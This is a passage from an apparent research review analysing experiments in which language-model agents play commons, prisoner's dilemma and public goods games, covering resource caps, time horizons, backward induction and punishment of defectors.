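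Curvo and colleagues mixed models within a group, which gives a more natural test because no prompt tells anyone to be greedy. GPT-4o-mini supplied the overfishers:

| Group | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 |
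| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 |

In one such group, a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke took a double share of 20 tons. In the conversation that followed, John, a DeepSeek-V3 agent, pointed out that Luke had taken more than the others, said he understood the wish for more income, and warned that the lake would not recover if everyone did the same. He suggested a cap of 10 tons each and asked for the others' views. Luke admitted that he had wanted to get ahead and agreed to take 10 tons the next month if everyone else did too.

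Nobody threatened Luke or asked for compensation. GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch after conversations like this one, so it seems to have needed the information more than a penalty. But John's cap is too high for the following month. If the others had taken 10 tons each, the lake would be at 80 tons, and taking 10 tons each from then on would empty it in the fourth month, as in the second row of the earlier table. DeepSeek-V3 agents avoided this by fishing below their usual share when the stock was low. The GPT-4-turbo groups collapsed in about the same time, perhaps because they kept to a cap that had become too high for the stock. When GPT-4-turbo played only with copies of itself, it took the ideal amount every month.

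### Norms that agents vote on without knowing the payoffs

GovSim's prompts describe how the fish regrow. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) leave out the payoff rules, so agents have to infer them from what happens. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock of fish. It eats a fixed amount and starves if its savings run out. Agents see how a few others are doing and can imitate them, and they can punish another agent at a loss to themselves. At the end of the round, each agent proposes a one-sentence norm, the group votes, and the winning norm goes into every agent's next prompt.

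The agreed cap may be vague, because the agents judge whether someone has broken it and no program checks the catch against a numerical limit.

The researchers ran each condition ten times for up to 50 rounds, with some agents starting from altruistic beliefs and others from selfish ones. When fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically ended near round 30. GPT-4o hardly changed the effort its norms called for, whereas DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its target early and cautiously raised it after round 40. When fish regrew slowly, the larger models lasted longer if they started altruistic, and the smaller ones collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs.

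A run here also ends when the first agent starves, so a short survival time doesn't always mean overfishing. With fast regrowth, some altruistic groups of smaller models fished too little and starved while the stock was still healthy. A cap can fail by being too strict, and an enforcer who only looks for excessive catches would miss this.

Gupta and colleagues removed voting, imitation or both in tests with three of the models to find out what helped groups last. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, those with imitation alone 18, and those with voting alone 27. Voting alone worked especially well when the agents started out selfish (38 rounds). Imitation may harm such groups because overfishers look successful until the stock runs down. Punishment stayed available throughout, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents followed a norm because they accepted it or because others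 might punish them.

### An energy reserve that nobody can discuss

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 in a game where agents have no way to agree on a cap. Four copies of a model act as households with solar power and a shared energy reserve. The prompt tells each one to keep its own electricity running for as long as the game lasts. It also says that heavy use of the reserve can reduce future capacity for everyone, but it doesn't ask for cooperation. Agents see the reserve's level and the day's expected inflow, but not what the others took, the number of rounds (24), or the level at which to maintain the reserve.

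A reserve of size S with capacity K gains rS(1 − S/K) each day, where r is the regrowth rate. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero as the reserve empties. K is 60 kWh, and the households together need 11 kWh a night beyond what they can supply themselves. The researchers varied only r, so that the largest possible daily gain was sometimes above 11 kWh and sometimes below it.

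They scored each run by its reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half full, and a gap of 1 means it was always empty. For comparison, they calculated what a planner who cares about all four households would do, and what four purely self-interested optimisers would do. The planner had a gap of 0 in every condition. The last two columns give the self-interested optimisers' gap when each round counts for 90% or 95% as much as the one before it.

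| Largest daily gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 | Self-interested, 90% | Self-interested, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

All three models maintained the reserve when it could cover their needs and overused it when it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. The households could have prevented this by saving about 1.8 kWh a night between them, or less than half a kilowatt-hour each out of a nightly demand of 10. They suffered from the shortage themselves, since they had to buy energy from the grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the game.

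Self-interested optimisers who give enough weight to the future also preserve the reserve, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the result. The models' results look more like those of impatient optimisers. If each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, an outcome ten rounds away counts for 60% of an immediate one. At 90%, it counts for 35%.

That comparison doesn't show what caused the outcome. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. The agents weren't breaking a cap, because nobody had given them one. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't help GPT or Grok, which suggests that the causes differ between models.

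Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that coordination can be a large part of the problem when agents can't talk. In GovSim runs without conversations, the total gain was 207 when each agent tried to predict the others and respond to them. It rose to 400 when each agent instead worked out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, and took its own share. Copies of one model tend to arrive at the same division, so they can sometimes do without an explicit agreement. Agents from different developers may be less likely to arrive at the same division.

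### Caps that agents turn into law

Few studies test a quota that agents know about and could break. In a version of GovSim with elected leaders, every agent still chooses its own catch. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closer to a binding rule. Five agents write laws as short computer programs, which can set catch limits, fine members, move savings between them or expel someone. A checker tests each law, the agents vote on it, and the program then applies it every month, so a cap they agree to is imposed on them.

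Each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out for good if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. When the lake is full at 100 tons, the five agents need 35 tons and can take 50. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of groups that lasted 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5% with talk alone to 75% with laws. With 40 runs per condition, the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Measured overfishing barely changed, from 20.8% to 19.8%, so closer compliance with the biological limit is unlikely to explain much of the gain. Some of it may have come from laws that shared out savings.

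Rehm then cut the lake's capacity to 56 tons. At most, the group could take 28 tons a month without depleting the stock, or 5.6 for each of the five agents, which is less than any of them needs from the lake to survive without another source. Only one of 40 groups with laws avoided starvation. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised this to 11 of 40, as did letting the agents reason at length. Ten of the successful treasury groups kept all five members, whereas all 11 successful reasoning groups reduced their membership.

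In the groups without these aids, agents often drafted laws to expel members but hardly ever passed them. Across all levels of scarcity, they approved 35% of proposed catch caps and 1.6% of expulsion laws when the ballot named the member to be expelled. Rehm also had models vote repeatedly on versions of a single expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Most of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had generally noticed it. Agents may therefore accept a strict limit in advance more readily than one that immediately expels a named member.

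## How the time horizon changes behaviour

The simplest sanction in a repeated game is to stop cooperating with a defector. It needs no inspector or fine, but it deters defection only while there are rounds left. Its strength therefore depends on the time horizon, which is how many rounds the player believes remain, or how likely the player believes another round is.

Experimenters set the horizon in one of three ways. They can state the number of rounds, so that agents know which is the last. They can leave the number out, as in the energy-reserve game, so agents have to guess. Or they can state a continuation probability, the chance that the game goes on after the current round. Only the information in the prompt can affect an agent's choices, and it may differ from the rule the program follows. For example, Liu and colleagues told their models there was a 99% chance of another round, but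 always stopped after 200 rounds.

### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exactly ten times. In round 10, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The partner can't retaliate afterwards, so both defect. In round 9, both players know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating therefore brings no later benefit, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

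This is backward induction. It predicts defection from the first round, which leaves each player with 10 points instead of 30.

The argument for defecting from the start assumes that the players know which round is last and that each expects the other to reason the same way. Suppose the partner instead plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Defecting in all ten rounds then earns 14 points, and cooperating in all ten earns 30. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32. A model that defects from the start may have followed the textbook argument correctly and still earn less than half of what it could.

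### When the threat of permanent defection is enough

With a continuation probability, there is no last round to reason back from. Call the probability δ, and write T for the payoff from defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Suppose both players use the grim trigger, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

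R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the continuation probability must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The four-player public goods game from the first section has the same threshold, (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5.

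Permanent defection is the harshest threat available, and milder threats need a longer horizon to deter defection. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, cooperate during one round of retaliation and then return to mutual cooperation. That earns 5 + 0 over the two rounds, compared with 3 + 3δ for cooperating in both, so tit-for-tat deters this only if δ is at least two thirds.

Selfish players can keep cooperating in every round when the condition holds, but they may not. Two players who each expect the other always to defect have no reason to cooperate at any δ, so defection above the threshold is not necessarily a mistake.

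### A stated chance that the game will end

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments with these payoffs. Three of the tournaments allow a direct comparison of time horizons. Each began with 24 players: two copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and ten scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat and the grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases. In every phase, all the players played each other, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase.

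Before every move, the prompt gave the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after the current round. That chance was 10% in one tournament, 25% in another and 75% in the third, so the chance of another round (δ) was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Matches also stopped at 30 rounds, but even with a 10% chance of ending, fewer than one in 20 got that far.

The table's first two rows follow from the formulas above and do not account for the 30-round limit. The other rows show the percentage of moves on which the model cooperated.

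| | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points from cooperating with a grim-trigger partner | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Expected points from defecting against it | 14 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini, all moves | 85.2 | 76.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemini, after the partner exploited it | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Gemini, after it exploited the partner | 20.2 | 12.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all moves | 87.6 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
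| GPT-4o-mini, after the partner exploited it | 15.5 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after it exploited the partner | 33.3 | 55.9 | no cases |

Gemini became harsher when the game was likely to end sooner, and at a 75% chance of ending it defected almost always, as a selfish player should. GPT-4o-mini became less harsh, mainly after it had successfully exploited a partner. It then returned to cooperation 56% of the time when the chance of ending was 25%, up from 33%. Its forgiveness of partners who had exploited it changed little, and the 16.7% in the last column looks like one case out of six. By the third phase of the 75% tournament, no copies of GPT-4o-mini were left, while Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

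Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so differences of a few percentage points may be noise, but the gap between 2.2% and 95.7% is far too large to be.

The models also wrote a short rationale for each move, and two other models classified a tenth of these. In the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified rationales referred to the horizon, compared with three of GPT-4o-mini's ten. In one rationale, GPT-4o-mini correctly cited the 75% chance of ending, then chose to cooperate because this might build trust if the game went on. But with a 25% chance of continuing after each round (δ = 0.25), a player can expect only a third of a further round. Mutual cooperation earns 2 points more per round than mutual defection, so the trust is worth about 0.7 points, while cooperating gives up 2 points now if the partner cooperates.

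It is less clear how precisely Gemini calculated. Its cooperation fell by 8 points between the 10% and 25% tournaments, although the threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain cooperation in both. In the 25% tournament, it cooperated in 63% of the classified moves whose rationale mentioned the horizon and in 82% of the others. It may have treated any shortening of the horizon as a reason to defect. But several of the scripted opponents defect whatever their partner does, so the best cooperation rate against these opponents isn't obvious.

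### A known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April 2026, tested 25 models in games of known length. Its evidence on the final rounds comes from 7,668 ten-round sequences, pooled from several prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and other social dilemmas. Human players typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

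Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time at the start and in 56% to 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87%, stayed above 54% through round 9 and dropped to 0% in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ended at 0%. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% throughout.

Gemini 3 Pro's drop is good evidence that it used the information about which round was last, since nothing about its partners changed so abruptly. This pattern also earns the maximum of 32 points against tit-for-tat. In the terms used earlier, Gemini 3 Pro is a fairly skilled opportunist. GPT-5 Nano's play matches the prediction of backward induction, but a model that always defected regardless of the horizon would play the same way.

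The paper classes the Claude models as "terminal cooperators" and suggests that they value cooperation for its own sake, though it concedes that they may simply not be inclined to reason backwards. A simpler reading is that they reciprocate. The frontier models, including Claude Opus, played only against scripted strategies, some of which defect regardless, and only once per pairing. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. An agent that reciprocated in every round, including the last, would also start near 100% and settle at a lower figure once the hostile partners had defected. Opus looks like a reciprocator here, and there is little doubt that it would usually defect in a last round against a partner who had just defected.

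Opportunists can be harder to detect than habitual defectors. Gemini 3 Pro defects in the last round, so it would pass any test of cooperation that stopped at round 9. Deterring that defection would take something like a fine or a forfeited deposit. Treaties with an expiry date raise the same difficulty.

Cooperation can also fade before the end. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini Pro agents play a ten-round game in which each chooses a quantity to produce, and each unit becomes less profitable as the total rises. The pair does best if each produces 3.75 units, whereas two selfish players would each settle at 5. In one run, the agents gradually cut their output to 3.75 over the first five rounds. In another, one agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the exact selfish best response.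 Without a stated number of rounds, agents switched erratically between short-term and long-term play. These are a few illustrative runs, and at least some of the prompts included coaching to cooperate.

### A model that responds to the kind of horizon

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, asks whether models work out the consequences of a time horizon at all. Level-k theory describes how deeply people reason about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Teo hypothesises that a model picks up a level for each type of game during training and doesn't revise it as the game unfolds.

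The tests used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the horizon experiment, four copies of a model played the public goods game with 20 tokens each. Depending on the prompt, the models read that the game would last ten rounds, that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, or only that there would be "a series of rounds". An 80% chance is well above the threshold of 0.5, but such a game lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed version.

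The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more with the 80% chance than with ten fixed rounds, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. The smaller models didn't distinguish between the two. But the large model didn't reason back from the end. When the prompt added "This is the final round", it still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. In Teo's comparison data from humans, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the models' contributions stayed flat or rose on average at every model size.

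The large model wasn't ignoring its partners. Asked what it would do if the others contributed a given amount, it gave about half a token more for each extra token from them, close to what people do. It responded to other players and to the general kind of game, but not to its position within the game. (Teo also tried adding a punishment stage, which belongs with the evidence on peer punishment in the next section.)

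The sample prompt for the final-round test describes a ten-round task, lists the results of two rounds and then labels the current round as the last. If the models saw the prompt in that form, they had reason to doubt that the round was the last, which weakens the test. Teo accepts that larger models may well be capable of backward induction, and Gemini 3 Pro's endgame behaviour also suggests this.

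### Armed rivals with a deadline

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) put GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini into a security dilemma, where both sides prefer peace to war but each fears waiting while the other attacks. In every period, two copies of a model choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking a passive rival, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacks.

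All games had a limit of ten periods, and two conditions differed only in whether the agents knew it. Of the 80 games in each condition, 52 (65%) ended in war when the agents didn't know the limit, and all 80 did when they knew it. Sonnet's war rate rose from 0% to 100%. Two other changes to the unknown-horizon game had smaller effects on the 65% war rate. Adding a third agent raised it to 81%, while adding public messages to the original game lowered it to 43%.

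With a deadline, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period, and Chupilkin concludes from this that the deadline often pulled conflict forward. But 51 wars began in the first period even without a deadline. Wars that began later rose from 1 to 20, so most of the increase came from games in which peace held for at least one period and then failed. Only one war began in period 10. Agents mostly tried to strike before that obvious moment, as we would expect when unravelling is incomplete.

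The agents' private reasoning fits this account. The share of entries in which an agent reasoned backwards from the end rose from 1% to 27%. One Gemini agent explicitly used backward induction from period 10 to period 1 and concluded that the only rational strategy was to attack at once.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the information Gemini was given. Chupilkin's prompt ranked the outcomes but gave no numbers, and in this game an attack also ends all future payoffs. Suppose that the outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0, that payoffs add up over time, and that both sides will attack in period 10. If its rival waits in period 9, an agent gets 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting and 5 by attacking, so attacking is better, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. If mutual restraint is worth 4.5 instead of 3, waiting gets 5.5 and attacking still gets 5. Peace can then last until the final period,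 although the ranking is the same. Gemini seems to have recognised a textbook problem and applied the standard solution without checking whether it fitted this game.

### A deadline that the models never saw

Researchers can make a similar mistake. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier analysis of seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could exchange promises. The first version of the paper described the last round as drawn at random between 7 and 15, with the upper limit known to the players. Backward induction from round 15 predicts defection throughout, so the models' sustained cooperation looked irrational.

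Every game ran for exactly 15 rounds, but the prompts gave the number of the current round without saying when the game would end, so an agent could not reason back from a known last round. Under the condition derived above, two selfish players can cooperate if each thinks, in every round, that another round is at least 50% likely. The behaviour that the first version counted as a departure from rational play was therefore compatible with rational play.

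A second error made the models' cooperation seem to decay. Some models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the program recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. With these counted, cooperation appeared to fall to 76%, as it might if the models expected the game to end. Among genuine answers, it was 95% in the first two rounds and still 90% in rounds 11 to 15. A reader of the original data could have wrongly concluded both that the models failed to apply backward induction and that an endgame had begun.

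### Calculating or recognising a cue

A model can react to a horizon because it has calculated the value of future rounds, or because phrases such as "another round" and "final round" tend to go with certain behaviour in its training data. Describing the same horizon in two ways can help separate these explanations. For example, a game with a 0% chance of continuing is a one-round game, so a model that calculates the value of future rounds should play the same way under either description.

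Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, made this comparison by repeating a human experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005. They tested GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 and 3.7. Each fixed length in the design equals the average length of a game with a continuation probability. These are the percentages of cooperative moves:

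| Horizon | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| 0% chance of another round | 9.2 | 33.3 |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| 50% chance of another round | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| 75% chance of another round | 37.6 | 37.8 |

People treated games fixed at one round the same as games with a continuation probability of zero, which also last one round. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned the zero probability. Nearly all of this difference comes from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 38% of the fixed one-round games and in 100% of the zero-probability games.

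The models also failed to cooperate more when another round became more likely. Mutual cooperation paid 65 in this experiment, defecting alone 100 and mutual defection 35, which puts the threshold for sustaining cooperation at a 35/65 chance of another round, or about 54%. When the chance rose from 50% to 75%, crossing that threshold, people cooperated 10 percentage points more often, but the models' average didn't rise. People didn't follow the threshold exactly either, since their cooperation had already tripled at 50%, just below it. These models are much older than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6, so the result is weak evidence of how current models behave.

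Liu and colleagues (October 2026) isolated the wording differently. They gave small open-weight models identical records of past play and changed only the instructions about the future. In one version, the current round was the last. In the other, there was a 99% chance of another round, later players would see the current move, and the goal was to maximise long-run points. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, from the final-round version to the continuing one. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money. Both do well if both claim the maximum, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so for this game the table shows the change in the size of the claim on a scale from 0 to 100.

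| Game | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on example answers | Trained further on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Public goods | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |

The same words made agents more restrained with a common resource and more inclined to undercut each other in the traveler's dilemma. In public goods games, the effect changed sign between stages of training, but it varied so much across the seven model families that the sign isn't reliable.

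In this version of the common resource game, the stock doesn't carry over and payoffs depend only on what everyone takes in the current round. Holding back therefore saves no fish for later, even though the result looks like foresight. A selfish agent could still hold back to keep others cooperating. But that motive applies equally to the public goods game, where a 99% chance of another round should also be enough to sustain cooperation and hardly changed behaviour. The models may have learned that shared resources and long futures call for conservation, as they do in most real fisheries.

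Past defections affected contributions to the public good even in a declared last round. Contributions were lower when the records were shown than when they were hidden, by 16 points after fine-tuning on examples and by 12 points after the later training. A selfish player's best move in a last round doesn't depend on the past, but reacting to past defections doesn't by itself prove confusion, because people also retaliate when they have nothing to gain from it.

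Sensitivity to the horizon therefore shows only that the model has registered the information and that it affects the model's choice. Gemini 3 Pro's endgame supports a stronger claim, because the model timed its defection to the exact round. Weighing the future against the payoffs is a separate ability, which an experiment could test by moving the threshold while keeping the horizon fixed. With a 40% chance of another round and the usual payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threat of permanent defection is too weak to sustain cooperation. If mutual cooperation pays 4 instead of 3, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and the same threat is sufficient. A model that calculates should be more willing to cooperate in the second game, even if both prompts describe the future in the same words. Payne and Alloui-Cros changed the probability but kept the payoffs fixed, while Liu and colleagues varied the payoffs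 but offered only a last round or a 99% chance of another, so neither experiment makes this comparison.

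## Whether agents pay to punish defectors

Withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone in the group, and the threat weakens when few rounds remain. A player who pays to punish can aim the penalty at one defector and impose it immediately, even in the last round. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment with people, this kind of punishment kept contributions high to the end. For it to work, players have to be willing to pay for it and direct it at those who give little. Its targets then have to give more, or players have to give enough beforehand to avoid it. The average contribution alone doesn't show which of these steps failed.

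### A group with sanctions and a group without

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game in which each could choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. They based it on a game that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Each agent contributes up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which is multiplied by 1.6.

Every agent gets a second allowance of 20 tokens. Agents in the group without sanctions keep it. Members of the sanctioning group see each other's contributions and can spend the allowance on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes 3 from the target. If nobody punishes, each agent earns 52 tokens per round when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

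The researchers ran the games between January and March 2025, so all the models are now old. These are the averages, with the figures for people from the original experiment:

| Players | Contribution | In the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | 86% (final rounds) | – | – |
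| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 92% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 83% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 53% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 44% | 51% | 43.5 |
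| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 24% | 69% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. The four models without extended reasoning moved towards high contributions, mostly inside the sanctioning group. o1-mini's agents left that group and ended up contributing nothing. o3-mini, at its low and medium settings, contributed around 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini-high alternated between cooperation and defection, but each was run only once, so this "unstable" pattern is based on just two games.

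One o1-mini agent reasoned that the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. That is correct for an agent already in that group, but joining it was a poor choice if the others were cooperating in the sanctioning group. A defector alone in the group without sanctions earns 40 tokens, while each member of a fully cooperative sanctioning group earns 52.

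The researchers link joining the sanctioning group to higher earnings, but o3-mini is an exception. Its agents always joined the group at the medium setting, yet they earned less than at the low setting, where they joined 43% of the time.

### The price of deterring one defector

Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group and six contribute everything. If the seventh contributes nothing, the pot grows from 120 tokens to 192, and each member gets 27.4. The defector also keeps its own 20, so it has 47.4 tokens before sanctions, which is 15.4 more than the 32 it would have had if it had contributed.

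If each of the other six members spends one punishment token, the defector loses 18 tokens and ends up 2.6 tokens worse off than if it had contributed. Five punishment tokens remove only 15, which leaves the defector 0.4 tokens better off. The group therefore needs all six tokens to make defection unprofitable, but each member would be better off if another member spent two and it spent none.

Punishment costs little compared with what it can gain. If the defector goes back to contributing 20 tokens, every other member earns 4.6 more per round, so a single agent could pay for all six punishment tokens and recover the cost within two rounds. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to punish if it expects the punishment to work, the game to last long enough, and no one else to punish the defector.

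The earnings in the table also indicate how much the models punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens: the one the punisher pays and the three the target loses. If each agent contributes c tokens and assigns m punishment tokens on average, average earnings are

40 + 0.6c − 4m

Solving for m gives almost no punishment for GPT-4o, about one token per agent per round for Llama-3.3-70B, nearly two for GPT-4o-mini and 2.6 for o3-mini-high. GPT-4o-mini's agents contributed generously, but punishment destroyed more than four fifths of the resulting gain. In the o3-mini-high game, punishment destroyed more than the contributions had created, so the agents earned less than they would have if all seven had contributed nothing.

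No agent in the Llama or GPT-4o-mini groups contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so their punishments fell on players who had contributed more than a quarter of their endowment. These are not the players a group would need to spend the most to deter.

### Rewards can deter too

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that all the models, unlike people, strongly preferred rewards to punishments, and suggest that this raises doubts about whether models understand deterrence. That description is too strong for some of the reasoning models. For example, o3-mini-high gave 0.88 punishments for every reward.

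The inference about deterrence is weak for a different reason. GPT-4o's groups had no free riders and almost no punishment. We would see this if the threat of punishment deterred every would-be free rider, but also if the agents never considered punishing anyone.

Rewards can also deter defection if players reserve them for contributors. Suppose each of the seven members gives three reward tokens to every other player who contributed in full. When all contribute in full, each spends 18 tokens on rewards and receives 18. A player who stops contributing loses the 18 tokens it would have received, which is more than the 15.4 gained by defecting. The six punishment tokens would also have removed 18 tokens. Llama's agents may have rewarded each other about this much. If the ratio in the table counts tokens, one punishment token per agent implies roughly 17 reward tokens, out of an allowance of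 20.

However, rewards make second-order free riding much more tempting. A member who contributes but rewards nobody saves 18 tokens every round, while one who leaves punishment to the others saves one token, and only when somebody has defected. The others can't retaliate against a free rider later, because the program shuffles the players' labels between rounds.

Rewarding others may therefore be sensible in this game, though the averages don't show whether agents rewarded only contributors. Putting a scripted free rider in the group would test this more directly. An agent that uses sanctions to deter free riding should stop rewarding that player and, if that isn't enough, start punishing it.

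### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Models also pay to punish when they haven't been harmed themselves. In an experiment in *Outraged AI* (2025), a model or a person watches one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or up to 20 to 10 in the divider's favour. The observer can then punish the divider at a cost that varies from 0 to 9 points. The paper concludes that models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. An agent like this would be willing to act as an enforcer, but it might keep punishing when the cost exceeds the benefit.

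Reputation can make up for some of the cost of punishing. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents with assigned personas and instructions to consider what others think sent 22% more money to partners who had paid to punish selfish behaviour. Agents punished 16% less when punishment was private, so most punishment didn't depend on an audience. The researchers built these agents to reproduce human results, so they are not typical models. Still, the experiment shows a benefit that enforcers couldn't get in the sanctioning game, where shuffled labels prevented them from building a reputation.

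### When punishment lowers contributions

Teo's study of Qwen 2.5 models, whose main results concern time horizons, also included a version of its four-player game with punishment. After seeing the contributions, each agent could assign up to 10 points to each other player. A point cost the punisher 1 token and removed 3 from the target. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. For the models, they fell slightly at every size:

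| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra points received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that agents punished generous players more than stingy ones. Some people do this too, often in revenge for earlier punishment. The models showed almost no sign of revenge, since the punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with what it assigned in the next. Two of the models that punished generous players more, those with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, already did so in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

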